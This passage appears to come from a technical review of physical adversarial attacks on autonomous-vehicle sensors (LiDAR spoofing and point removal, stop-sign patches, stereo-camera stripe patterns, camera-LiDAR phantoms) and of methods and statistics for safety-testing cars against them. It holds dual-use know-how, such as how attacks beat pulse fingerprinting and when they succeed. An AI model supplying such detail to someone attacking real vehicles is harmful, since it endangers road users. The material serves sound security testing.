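In another test, the vehicle was driving at 15 km/h when the laser created a phantom wall. It stopped in front of the wall and stayed there until the attack ended. Sato and colleagues chose the speeds to protect their equipment and because their test road was short. They report no success rate for either closed-loop test, so it is unclear how reliably the attacks would work again.

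The researchers consider a crash at higher speed "very likely" to be feasible. The detection figures support this for a car that relies only on a LiDAR like the Horizon. They did not test a commercial robotaxi, which they acknowledge may have its own protections.

### Which LiDAR features weakened the attack?

Random pulse timing protects against the phantom wall but not against flooding, which does not have to match the LiDAR's timing.

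Pulse fingerprinting is more effective against flooding. In a laboratory test on the AT128 and another LiDAR with fingerprinting, ordinary flooding removed at most about 20% of the points in the target area. A version that concentrates on the moments when the LiDAR scans the target removed 100% on one and 96% on the other. Outdoors, with everything stationary, this version hid a car 12 metres away with a 98% success rate. Fingerprinting also varies in strength between LiDARs, and ordinary flooding removed all the points in the target area on a third LiDAR that has it.

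The concentrated attack is harder to carry out because the attacker has to receive the LiDAR's signal during each scan. When the car was moving, the attacker's device sometimes lost this signal. The attack is also less effective over a wider angle. On one of the LiDARs, it removed 96% of points over 20 degrees but 38% over 60 degrees.

Sato and colleagues point out that manufacturers added these features to stop LiDARs from disturbing one another, not for security. They also note that flooding leaves a distinctive pattern of random points. A car could recognise this pattern and slow down.

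### Traffic signs and cars on sale

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four production cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Each has a camera that recognises traffic signs and a display that shows them to the driver. Two recognise stop signs, and three recognise speed limits. Wang also led the 2023 study of simulated cars and stop signs.

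The researchers printed three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, which are meant to hide a sign. They did not know how the cars' software worked, so they designed each pattern using two public detectors and hoped it would also work on the cars. They drove each car past the signs three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the display did not show the sign when the driver needed it, which was before the car passed a stop sign or as it passed a speed limit sign.

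The tests covered 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public detector. Two succeeded in all three runs, and the other 28 failed in all three. Both successes were against the same car's stop-sign recognition, and the same six patterns had no effect on the other car that recognises stop signs. None of the attacks hid a speed limit from any car.

Success rates in the original papers did not predict which attacks would work on cars. FTE had the highest rate against detectors the attacker had not seen (89.8%), but it failed against every car. RP2, which had the lowest rate (18.9%), was one of the two attacks that succeeded.

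Three runs are too few to establish a rate of 100% or zero. An attack that works 40% of the time will succeed in all three runs in about 6% of tests, and one that works 60% of the time will fail in all three just as often. Wang and colleagues argue that a few more runs would be unlikely to change the results, since each run already gives the car several chances to detect the sign. But those chances are not independent, because they share the same light, print and route.

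The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They based this estimate on the total sales of five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four brands. Attacks did not transfer from one car to another, so they may not work on other models of the same brand either.

### Cars that remember a sign

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars' memory had protected them. To test this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory in every run. The researchers call this spatial memorisation because the car stores the sign until it passes the sign's position, however long that takes. An ordinary tracker usually drops an object within three seconds.

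This memory makes it harder to hide a sign, because a single successful detection can be enough for the whole approach. It also makes it easier to create a false one. To calculate both effects, the researchers divide the approach into segments just long enough for the car to memorise a sign:

m = d / (v × t)

Here m is the number of segments, d the distance at which the detector first finds a normal sign, v the car's speed and t the time needed to memorise the sign. Let f₁ to f_m be the attack success rates in the segments, measured as shares of frames. A hiding attack has to succeed in every segment:

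success of a hiding attack = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m

A false sign has to appear in only one segment, so the attack fails only if it fails in all of them:

success of an appearing attack = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − f_m)

Suppose there are five segments and the attack works in half the frames of each. The hiding attack then succeeds in 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, of approaches, and the appearing attack in 96.9%. An average over the frames would give 50% for both, a difference of 46.9 percentage points in each case. For the hiding attack, the gap is largest, at 53.5 points, when the attack works in 67% of frames.

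Researchers usually measure success over fixed distance ranges that do not match these segments. If there are n ranges, the formula raises each range's success rate to the power m / n before multiplying.

Wang and colleagues reprinted the three attacks and tested them outdoors on the public detectors they were designed for. They then calculated the success rates with memory included.

| Hiding attack | Average over frames | With memory | Difference |
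|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 50.2 points |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 42.0 points |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 42.3 points |

RP2 worked in almost every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Averaging the success rates hides this weak range, while multiplying them gives it great weight. On six other detectors that the patterns were not designed for, the average success rate fell from 39.1% to 12.6%, a smaller gap of about 26 points.

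The new metric can also reverse a comparison between attacks. When success was measured by frames, SIB's hiding attack was about three times as effective as its appearing attack on the original detector. With memory included, the appearing attack succeeded in 87.6% of approaches and the hiding attack in 45.1%. The tests on production cars covered only hiding attacks, so they do not show whether a false sign would be as effective against those cars.

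The calculated rates depend heavily on t, and the experiments showed only that one second is enough. At 30 mph, RP2's success rate is about 2% if the car needs half a second to memorise the sign, but 15% if it needs a full second. The 6.6% in the table is an average over three speeds and many possible values of t. The formula also treats the segments as independent, although a pattern that fails in one may be more likely to fail in the next.

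Memorising signs cannot fully explain why the attacks failed. The one car that did not memorise signs resisted all six patterns, and the car that overlooked the stop sign did memorise them. Differences between the cars' detectors may matter at least as much.

Wang and colleagues call the rates with memory "system-level", but the system they mean is the sign-recognition function, not the whole car. A driver who sees the stop sign can still stop when the symbol is missing, but the same error could make a car that stops for signs by itself cross the stop line.

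### Stripes that change a distance

A stereo camera finds the same detail in the images from its two lenses and calculates depth from the shift between them:

depth = focal length × distance between the lenses / shift between the images

In a stereo camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and lenses 12 centimetres apart, an object 15 metres away shifts by 8 pixels between the two images. If the object has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour. The measured shift then becomes either 12 pixels, which places the object at 10 metres (5 metres too close), or 4 pixels, which places it at 30 metres (15 metres too far).

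In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) found that simple repeating patterns give an attacker fine control over this error. They traced the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and how the cameras are calibrated. They tested two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks, a model that combines stereo images with LiDAR, and two commercial cameras. On one of the cameras, the ZED2, an attacker could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer.

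In a driving test with a real vehicle at a controlled facility, an attack lasting half a second triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving system. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes projecting a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle so that part of the vehicle seemed closer than it was. The evidence that the attack is feasible at speeds up to 40 km/h comes only from the CARLA simulator.

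Testers can use the needless-braking rule to judge whether such a stop is a failure. If a car travelling at 40 km/h has a stationary vehicle 20 metres ahead, it needs to brake at 3.1 metres per second squared. If the vehicle appears 12 metres closer, the car calculates that it needs 7.7. Braking at 6 would fail the rule, because it is more than 2 metres per second squared above what the true distance requires. The opposite error is more dangerous, because the car may brake too late if the vehicle seems 20 metres farther away than it is.

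Simple repetition was less successful in an earlier study. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that repeated textures worked well in digital images but poorly when printed. Adding regular gaps to form stripes made them much more effective, and the resulting patch also deceived a commercial Intel RealSense camera. *DepthVanish* optimised both the texture and the stripes, whereas Bhupathiraju and colleagues designed their patterns without machine learning.

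Fences and other regular structures can cause the same error without an attacker, according to the University of Florida. Manufacturers therefore have to consider it as an ordinary hazard under ISO 21448 as well as in their security analysis. The researchers also developed a defence that detects ambiguous matches and suppresses the wrong depth.

### Does a second sensor help?

A second camera does not necessarily provide an independent check. A stereo camera calculates depth from two images, so an error in one can spoil the result. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), researchers put a scratched glass cover over one lens of a RealSense stereo camera and left the other clean. Part of the scene then appeared as a dense false surface much closer to the camera. The researchers compared depth readings of an unchanged scene and did not test how a vehicle would react.

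A different type of sensor is more useful, but how much it helps depends on what the car does when the two sensors detect different objects. In late fusion, each sensor's software detects objects separately, and the car then combines the lists. The car can accept an object if either sensor detects it, or only if both do.

Suppose a laser hides a real pedestrian from the LiDAR in 96% of frames, or creates a phantom in 90%. The camera misses a real pedestrian in 5% of frames and reports a false one at the phantom's position in 1%. If the errors are independent, the rules have these results:

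| Rule | Real pedestrian missed | Phantom accepted |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR alone | 96% | 90% |
| Either sensor is enough | 4.8% | 90.1% |
| Both sensors must agree | 96.2% | 0.9% |

Neither rule protects against both attacks. A car can use different rules in different situations, for example by slowing gently when only one sensor reports an object. In early fusion, a neural network receives the combined sensor data and learns how much weight to give each sensor, so engineers have to test the network to find out what rule it follows.

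The vehicle in Sato and colleagues' closed-loop attack detected objects with LiDAR alone, so the attack does not show how well sensor fusion works. They expect other sensor types to help but not to be a sufficient defence. Adding more LiDARs may help little, since usually only one covers a given area.

An attacker can also try to deceive the camera and LiDAR at once. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) studied a phantom object that appears at the same place in the camera image and the LiDAR data. They simulated the attack by inserting image patches and matching LiDAR points into 400 recorded scenes from KITTI, without using a projector or laser. Half the scenes had a false car and half had a false pedestrian, 20 to 40 metres ahead.

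An attack counted as a success if the detector reported the right class with a confidence above 0.5 and placed the box over the intended position. At the component level, attacks succeeded in 342 scenes (85.5%), with rates of 88% for cars and 83% for pedestrians.

The phantoms were copies of real objects from other scenes, so the rate mainly measures how often the detector recognises a realistic object pasted into the data. Khan and Hasan report no test that changed only the camera image or only the LiDAR data. Their detector, PointPillars, works mainly with LiDAR points, which might have been enough to create the phantoms. The experiment therefore does not show that changing both together defeated a check that would have stopped an attack on one sensor.

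Carrying out the attack on a road would be much harder because both false signals would have to reach the car within the same processing cycle, about a tenth of a second, and stay aligned as it moves. Khan and Hasan say their simulation leaves out conditions such as timing, sensor noise and changing light. A single object may be a simpler way to deceive several sensors. *The Next Frontier in AV Security*, a review of 48 studies, cites work in which adversarial objects interfered with LiDAR, camera and radar at the same time. Only a few of the studies it reviewed had examined fusion.

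### Which attacks violated a safety objective?

The table applies the same question to every test: did the whole machine do something it must avoid?

| Test | What happened | Safety objective violated? |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR removal at up to 60 km/h | The detector missed a pedestrian beside the lane | No, perception error only |
| LiDAR removal at 5 km/h | An automated vehicle hit a dummy car | Yes, it must not hit obstacles |
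| Phantom wall at 60 km/h | The LiDAR recorded false points | No, measurement error only |
| Phantom wall at 15 km/h | An automated vehicle stopped and stayed there | Yes, it must not stop without reason |
| Hidden stop sign at 5 mph | One production car did not display the sign | No, but a driver-assistance function failed |
| Stereo pattern, depth measurements | An obstacle appeared at the wrong distance | No, perception error only |
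| Stereo pattern, driving test | A driving system triggered emergency braking | Yes, if the true distance did not require it |
| Scratched lens cover | A false surface appeared closer | No, perception error only |
| Coordinated camera and LiDAR phantom | A detector reported phantoms in edited recordings | No, simulated perception error only |

The hidden stop sign would count as a violation if the manufacturer promised that the display would warn the driver of every stop sign. Under that objective, the car failed in all three runs with each of the two successful patterns. The test cannot show whether the car would meet the objective of not crossing the stop line, because the driver controlled the car.

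The two LiDAR removal tests, even taken together, also do not prove that the attack can cause a collision at 60 km/h. The fast runs used recent LiDARs and neural detectors, while the vehicle that crashed had an older LiDAR and simpler software. To test the claim directly, researchers would need an automated car travelling at 60 km/h, a soft pedestrian dummy in its lane, and runs without the attack in which the car stops in time.

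## Where in the system should a test introduce the error?

An engineer who wants to know whether a car stops for a pedestrian during a LiDAR attack can introduce the disturbance at four places. A real laser can interfere with the LiDAR of a car on a test track. A simulator can calculate what the LiDAR would record under that laser. A program can delete the pedestrian's points from the LiDAR data before the detector reads them. Or the engineer can leave out the sensor and the detector and remove the pedestrian from the list of objects that the planner receives.

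| Where the error enters | What is real | What the test leaves out | Cost | Verdict it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical scene or sensor | The attack, the sensor and the car | Most speeds, places and weather conditions | Highest | Whether this car failed in these conditions |
| Simulated scene or sensor | The driving software | Real light, materials and sensor noise | Moderate | Whether the car fails, as far as the simulator is accurate |
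| The model's input | The model and any software after it | Evidence that a physical attack could cause this change | Low | Whether the model, or the car in a closed loop, withstands this change to the data |
| Perception's output | Planning and control | The detector and the cause of the error | Lowest | Whether the rest of the system tolerates this error |

Hu, Shen and colleagues, in *PASS*, cite a price of $250,000 for one fully equipped automated vehicle, and a team also needs a test track. They consider simulation better than a real vehicle in every respect except fidelity, because it is cheaper, safer, faster and easier to change and repeat. Safety also restricts what a track test can cover. For example, Sato and colleagues ran their closed-loop laser attacks at only 5 and 15 km/h, partly to protect their equipment.

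A test team can combine the four entry points. It can start by introducing errors at perception's output, where runs take little compute, to find which ones make the car break a pass/fail rule. It can then look for attacks that produce those errors in a simulated or real sensor, and drive the worst cases on a track.

### Replacing the detector with a model of its mistakes

A perception error model takes the true list of objects from a simulator and returns the list a detector might have produced. To build one, engineers run the detector on recordings in which they know where every object is. They measure how often it misses objects and how large its position errors are, for example at different distances. In the simulation, the model draws errors at random from these measurements. The simulator doesn't have to produce realistic images or LiDAR scans, because the detector doesn't run in the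 simulation.

In their 2023 stop-sign study, Wang and colleagues used a simple model of this kind, deleting correct detections at the rates they had measured on film. These rates depended on distance, so the errors changed with the car's position and the test could run in a closed loop.

An earlier model drew each miss independently of the others. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) mention later models that learn from recorded data how errors persist over time. Some of these are hidden Markov models, in which the chance of an error depends on a hidden state that carries over from one moment to the next.

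A simpler model, with only two states, shows why persistence matters. Suppose a detector misses a vehicle in 20% of frames. If the misses are independent, a gap lasts 1.25 frames on average, and the chance that it lasts at least six is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. Now suppose that the chance of a miss is 90% after a missed frame and 2.5% after a detection. The overall miss rate is still 20%, because

0.025 / (0.025 + 0.1) = 0.2

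But the average gap is now ten frames long, and 59% of gaps (0.9⁵) last at least six frames. A tracker that drops an object after six misses in a row would almost never lose the vehicle under the first model, but would lose it in most gaps under the second.

According to Nascimento and colleagues, some perception error models calculate each error from an object that really exists, so they can remove or move a vehicle but cannot easily create a phantom object. A model fitted to ordinary recordings describes ordinary mistakes, so to use it in an adversarial test, engineers have to measure the detector's errors again while the attack is running.

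### Six perception errors at a junction

Nascimento and colleagues chose six types of error, which they call hallucinations, and inserted them directly into the information that a simulated car's controller received. They did not imitate any particular detector.

The car had to cross a one-way street at a junction without traffic lights. Five vehicles with right of way approached on it at up to 54 km/h. The controller predicted when the junction would be free, chose a gap between the vehicles and adjusted the car's speed to arrive in the middle of that gap. A run ended when the car had crossed, caused a collision or stopped permanently.

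The researchers simulated 18,356 crossings on one laptop: 8,695 benign runs and 9,661 with error injection switched on. All runs included ordinary sensor noise. In half of the injection settings, a single random draw at the start decided whether the error would last for the whole run. In the other half, a new draw in every control cycle, about 70 times a second, switched the error on or off. The probability in each draw ranged from 1% to 50%.

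The study reports the odds of a collision, which are the probability of a collision divided by the probability of no collision. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds were twice those in the benign runs.

| Error | What the controller received | Odds ratio for a collision (95% interval) | Fall in average minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One crossing vehicle was missing | 5.20 (3.91–6.88) | 1.42 m |
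| Blind region | All vehicles in a sector 40 to 60 degrees wide were missing | 4.92 (3.69–6.54) | 1.85 m |
| Angular drift | Positions were rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.52 (1.94–3.27) | 1.72 m |
| Phantom object | The list included a vehicle that did not exist | 2.23 (1.53–3.17) | 1.60 m |
| Latency | The data were about 0.3 or 0.6 seconds late | 1.81 (1.11–2.81) | 1.11 m |
| Linear drift | All distances to the junction were wrong by the same percentage | 1.46 (0.68–2.74) | 1.52 m |

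The odds in the benign runs correspond to about 1.3 collisions per 100 crossings. With missed detections, the figure rises to about 6.3.

Errors of the same type had very different effects, which the averages don't show. Rotating the positions by 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.2, but none of the rotations to the left had a significant effect. A delay of 0.29 seconds also had no significant effect, while a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. At 54 km/h, a crossing vehicle travels 4.4 metres in 0.29 seconds and 8.7 metres in 0.58 seconds.

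When the missing or phantom vehicle was the third in the row, the odds fell to about a quarter of the benign value. The researchers attribute this to the scenario's layout. A different starting position or speed would probably change the result, so it does not mean that the error makes a car safer.

The study used a simple controller and a single junction, so its odds ratios do not apply to other cars or roads. The researchers also leave to future work how errors interact with filtering over time. A tracker filters out many brief errors, so a tester who injects errors into "perception's output" has to specify whether they enter before or after the tracker.

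### When the collision rule and the distance rule disagree

The verdict on linear drift depends on the pass rule. The drift did not significantly raise the odds of a collision, but it reduced the average minimum distance from 8.62 to 7.10 metres. A tester who counts only collisions would therefore report no proven effect, even though the drift brings the average below the limit under a rule that requires 8 metres.

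The study's definition of linear drift may help explain the difference. If every distance is 30% too long, a vehicle 100 metres from the junction appears to be 130 metres away. If the vehicle is travelling at 54 km/h, the controller predicts its arrival two seconds too late. The error shrinks to 3 metres when the vehicle is 10 metres away, so the controller may choose a poor gap at first and still have time to correct its speed.

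The collision result does not show that linear drift is harmless. The reported figures correspond to about nine collisions in roughly 500 runs, compared with six or seven expected at the benign rate. With so few collisions, linear drift could have had any effect from cutting the odds of a collision by a third to almost tripling them.

The injected errors alone can hardly explain the distance result. With a probability of 1% and a single draw at the start, about 99 runs in 100 contained no injected error. Yet across all the runs at 1%, the average minimum distance was 1.62 metres shorter than in the benign runs, almost as large a reduction as the 1.77 metres at 50%. Something else may have differed between the two groups, possibly the injection software, which was switched off in the benign runs. The odds of a collision, by contrast, followed the pattern one would expect if the errors caused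 the collisions. They were no higher than in the benign runs at 1% and 5%, and rose to 8.5 times the benign odds at 50%.

A tester can avoid this doubt by leaving the injection software on in the benign runs with the error probability set to zero. The log should also record how often an error actually occurred, as Nascimento and colleagues recommend for future studies.

Neither measure covers a car that waits at the junction forever. The researchers suggest adding the share of unsuccessful crossings, which corresponds to a mobility rule.

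### Stop signs in 45 simulated settings

Simulating the scene brings the detector back into the test. Shen and colleagues did this with PASS, a platform that connects a driving simulator to a complete chain of detection, tracking, planning and control. A tester can place a printed pattern in the simulated street, alter the sensor data before they reach the driving software, or replace a component inside that software. The platform can therefore test scene-level, sensor-level and input-level attacks.

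To demonstrate PASS, the researchers reproduced three scene-level attacks that hide a stop sign: ShapeShifter, RP2 and SIB. They tested the attacks in 45 combinations of five speeds from 10 to 30 mph, three kinds of daylight and three kinds of weather. The simulator drew the altered sign, and the detector had to find it in the resulting images.

All three attacks were highly effective at the component level. ShapeShifter hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres, and RP2 and SIB each hid it for 50 frames in a row at 10 mph. At the system level, however, RP2 and SIB never made the car cross the stop line, and ShapeShifter did so only at 10 mph.

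A tester can't assume that the highest speed is always the most dangerous. The tracker had found the sign from further away and kept it in memory after the detector lost it. At 10 mph, the car takes longer to cover the last few metres, so ShapeShifter could hide the sign in enough consecutive frames for the tracker to delete it. In the study by Wang and colleagues, however, the redesigned attack on YOLO v5 caused more violations at 35 mph than at 30.

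Whether RP2 and SIB fail also depends on the tracker's settings. A tracker that drops an object after six misses, like Apollo's, would have lost the sign during a 50-frame gap. The car might then have failed, even with the same detector and attack.

Hu and colleagues used an early version of PASS in two international competitions. In one task, teams designed a patch for the side of a truck to make a simulated car hit the truck. One patch had a component-level success rate of over 60% but did not cause a crash, because the tracker kept the truck in memory. Only a few patches hid the truck long enough to cause a collision.

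### LiDAR attacks on recorded drives

Adding a simulated attack to recorded sensor data takes less work than simulating a whole street, and the surroundings are real. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) applied simulated laser attacks to 195 recorded drives from the Waymo Open Dataset, each about 20 seconds long, and tested nine LiDAR detectors, one of which also uses a camera.

They created phantom objects by copying the LiDAR points of real cars from other recordings and placing them 15 to 20 metres ahead of the vehicle, up to 3 metres to either side. Some phantoms moved with the vehicle, while others started further away and stayed in place as it approached. For each laser direction, the software worked out whether the false point would hide the real points behind it.

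For removal attacks, the benchmark deletes most of the points in a sector around a real car. It uses success rates from experiments by Sato and colleagues, including one of 90% for a sector 60 degrees wide. On one of the LiDARs they tested, the real attack removed only 38% of the points over 60 degrees, so the benchmark is too severe for a sensor like that one.

Each attack lasted 32 frames, or about three seconds, and was followed by an equally long pause. A phantom counted as a success if the detector reported a box whose intersection over union with it was at least 0.7. A removal attack succeeded if no reported box overlapped the real car by that much.

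The detector MSF-8f reported 54% of the densest phantoms when they were fixed in place, but its average precision fell only from 74.4% to 74.1%. One reason is that about half the frames contained no attack, and the others had only one phantom each among many real objects. Detectors that scored higher on ordinary data generally resisted removal attacks better but reported more phantoms.

Zhang, Panse and colleagues suspect that a common training method causes this weakness. Engineers often paste copies of real cars into LiDAR scans to give the detector more examples, so the detector learns to accept cars that do not fit their surroundings. A phantom made from copied points looks much like one of these pasted cars.

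Some detectors combine several frames, but they still depend mostly on the current one. In a removal test, a detector that uses four frames missed the target about 47% of the time after one attacked frame and about 90% after four. In the first clean frame afterwards, the miss rate fell to about 15%, although the other three frames the detector used were still corrupted.

*ATLAS* is an open-loop test, and its attack success rates are component-level results. A phantom directly ahead counts the same as one in the next lane. The removal rate also includes cars that the detector would have missed without an attack and cars that it found in slightly the wrong place. If a box 4.5 metres long is 0.9 metres too far forward, the intersection over union is 3.6 / 5.4, or 0.67, which is low enough for the car to count as hidden.

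A tester can still use *ATLAS* to choose a detector or to find attacks worth testing in a closed loop. *ATLAS* reports that its results have not yet been checked against real laser equipment.

### Official driving tests with added attacks

*Safety2Drive* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) supplies the driving scenarios that *ATLAS* lacks. It has 70 test items in the CARLA simulator, based on standards and consumer test programmes, including ISO 34504 and Euro NCAP. The items include a pedestrian who suddenly crosses, a vehicle that cuts in and a stationary obstacle. A tester can add rain, sensor noise or an attack to each item and use the unmodified version as the benign run.

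The published experiments cover eight of the 70 items, each in ten variants. They show how much an attack's effect depends on the manoeuvre, and that testing only one manoeuvre can make a harmful attack look harmless. A patch lowered the camera detector's average precision from 0.84 to 0.38 when another vehicle approached from the opposite direction, but had no effect during a right turn. A camouflage pattern on a vehicle had little effect with the oncoming vehicle, but lowered average precision from 0.99 to 0.49 during the right turn.

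All the reported attacks were on individual components. The researchers also tested four complete driving systems in a closed loop, so the benchmark could be used for adversarial tests of a whole system, but they report no attacks on those systems.

### Driving models without a list of objects

An end-to-end model may have no list of objects from which engineers could delete a pedestrian. It represents the scene in internal numbers, and nobody knows which of them stand for the pedestrian. Changing some at random would not reproduce any known perception error.

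Nascimento and colleagues say that their method also works with end-to-end networks, because the injected errors change the inputs that the network uses to choose an action. This is true if the network receives a list of objects, but if it receives camera images, the engineers have to change the images. In a simulator, they can leave a pedestrian out of every camera image and LiDAR scan but keep his body in the simulated street, so that the car can still hit him. This tests what happens when an attack hides the pedestrian completely, but not whether any attack can do so.

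*AD²* reports three attacks on the camera images of two end-to-end models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in CARLA. The first blurs the images as if sound were disturbing the camera's stabiliser, the second adds coloured stripes like those caused by electromagnetic interference, and the third uses small pixel changes to create phantom objects. The other sensors, including LiDAR, kept working normally. The first two attacks imitate sensor-level attacks, but the researchers introduced all three at the models' input. The results therefore do not show how loud a sound or how strong a radio signal an attacker would need.

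The models drove one 1,130-metre route in dense traffic. In the worst case, the driving score fell by 99%. Attacks on only some of the frames caused severe failures, whereas in the modular systems described earlier, a tracker usually filtered out such brief errors.

The driving score combines two quantities:

driving score = percentage of the route completed × infraction penalty

The penalty starts at 1. Each collision with a pedestrian multiplies it by 0.5, with another vehicle by 0.6, and with a fixed object by 0.65. Running a red light multiplies it by 0.7, and running a stop sign by 0.8.

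A score can fall from 100 to 1 because the car stops after 1% of the route without breaking a rule, or because it completes the route but hits nine other vehicles. Each collision multiplies the score by 0.6, and 0.6⁹ is about 0.01. The first case violates a mobility objective and the second a collision objective. To apply separate pass/fail rules, a tester needs the number of infractions of each type, which *AD²* lists in its supplementary material, and the distance completed.

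The tests in *Safety2Drive* show how an infraction score can make a car that hardly moves look safe. The driving system LMDrive had a perfect infraction score in all eight scenarios, which Li, Wang and colleagues interpret as an advantage in preventing traffic violations. But it completed only 2% of the route in both the pedestrian and the cut-in scenario, so its score in those two is weak evidence of how it would have responded to the pedestrian or the other vehicle.

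Driving scores from the two studies are not comparable either, because *Safety2Drive* adds up infractions instead of multiplying penalties. In *AD²*, five collisions with pedestrians reduce the score to 3% of the route completed, compared with 17% in *Safety2Drive*.

### How far can a tester trust the simulator?

Shen and colleagues checked PASS by filming a ShapeShifter stop sign on 20 real-world approaches and repeating the approaches on a similar simulated road. The correlation between the real and simulated detection results averaged 0.75 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.80. They consider this sufficient for testing such attacks.

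A correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together, but not whether their values agree. If the real detector finds the sign in 20%, 40% and 60% of frames at three distances, and the simulated one finds it in 40%, 60% and 80%, the correlation is 1 even though the simulator overstates the detection rate by 20 percentage points at all three distances. The comparison also covered only detections of one kind of sign and did not include where the car stopped.

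Shen and colleagues give another reason to accept the gap between simulation and reality. They argue that a practical attack should work in different surroundings, and that a simulator is just another setting. This is a reasonable argument for taking an attack seriously if it succeeds in the simulator, but a much weaker one for passing a car when the attack fails there, because the simulator may have drawn the pattern with the wrong colours or too little detail.

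Even a moderate error in the simulated attack can change whether the system passes. In the earlier stop-line calculation, a tracker that needed three detections in a row failed in 32% of approaches when the detector missed half the frames, and in 76% when it missed 70%. If a printed pattern makes the detector miss 70% of frames on the road but only half in the simulator, the simulated car will fail less than half as often as the real one.

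The vehicle model can be wrong too. A car travelling at 30 mph needs 15 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and 16.3 metres at 5.5. If the simulator uses 6 but the real car achieves only 5.5, a car that stops 0.8 metres before the line in simulation would stop about half a metre past it on the road.

To measure the gap, the tester repeats some of the simulated runs on a track with the same speed, sign position and attack. The comparison should cover both the detection rate at each distance and the point where the car stops, because two errors can cancel out. For example, if the simulated detector finds the sign too late but the simulated brakes are too strong, the simulated car may still stop where the real one does.

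The tester needs matched runs both with and without the attack. These invented results show why:

| Run | Stop in the simulator | Stop on the track | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1.2 m before the line | 1.0 m before the line | 0.2 m |
| Attacked | 0.8 m before the line | 0.1 m past the line | 0.9 m |

The tester can use the difference found in the attacked runs to raise the limit, requiring a simulated car to stop at least 0.9 metres before the line. The limit should be higher if the difference varies from run to run. If the tester had compared only the benign runs, the simulator would have seemed accurate to 20 centimetres, and the attacked car would have passed with 0.8 metres to spare.

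If an attack is too dangerous to repeat on a track at full speed, the tester can test detection and braking separately. A person can drive the car past the attack while the tester records the detector's errors, as in the laser tests at 60 km/h, and a braking test can measure the stopping distance. The tester then puts both measurements into the simulation. This doesn't test how the whole car reacts at full speed, so a pass is still only a simulated result.

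## How many runs, and how strong an attacker, does a pass require?

A car that passes ten attacked runs out of ten may still have a failure rate of one in four. If it fails each run with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance that it passes n runs in a row is:

chance of no failure = (1 − p)^n

A car that fails 26% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all ten runs (0.74^10, with p = 26% and n = 10). A car that fails 10% of the time would pass all ten in 35% of tests, so ten passes can't rule out a 10% failure rate.

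To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean test, the tester sets this chance to 5% and solves for p. The result is the 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a test of this length would have less than a 5% chance of ending without a failure. It does not mean that this car's failure rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

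*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same formula to driving on public roads. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers in the United States (1.09 per 100 million miles), the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. An attack test needs far fewer runs because the tester stages the dangerous event in every run instead of waiting for it.

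The number of runs required also depends on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for vehicle components. At that level, 69 runs without a failure are enough to claim a failure rate below 1%, while 99% confidence requires 459.

The stop-sign study by Wang and colleagues found no violations in ten runs at each speed, so the true violation rate at any one speed could be as high as 26%. Pooling the three speeds gives 30 runs per attack and lowers the bound to 9.5%, but this bound applies only to the average rate over the three speeds.

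A tester who wants to allow a failure has to decide this beforehand and plan a longer test. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes 473 runs if one failure is allowed. Measuring a low failure rate takes even more runs than showing that it is below a limit. By a formula in the RAND report, an estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 failures, or 9,600 runs at a failure rate of 1%.

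Chance also affects the comparison with benign runs. In the earlier example, a car failed two of ten benign runs and seven of ten attacked runs. If the attack had no effect and the nine failures fell at random among the 20 runs, seven or more of them would be in the attacked group about 3.5% of the time.

### Independent runs from a fixed distribution

The formula assumes that each run is drawn independently from the same set of conditions. If a simulator repeats exactly the same approach 299 times, those runs count as only one result.

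Test-track runs on the same day share the light, the printed sign and the dirt on the lens. If the tester does 30 runs a day for ten days, and each day's conditions determine whether the attack works, the 300 runs carry no more information than ten, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%.

The system must also stay the same throughout the runs. Strigini (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, that the RAND argument assumes no change in the car or in how people use it. If a software update changes the tracker, the tester therefore has to start counting again.

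### The attacker picks the worst moment

Even with independent runs, a tester will underestimate the risk by randomizing something an attacker would choose. Suppose an attack on a ten-second approach works only if it begins within a particular half-second. An attacker who knows that half-second succeeds every time, but a tester who starts the attack at random moments will see a failure in 5% of runs and has a 21% chance of seeing none in 30.

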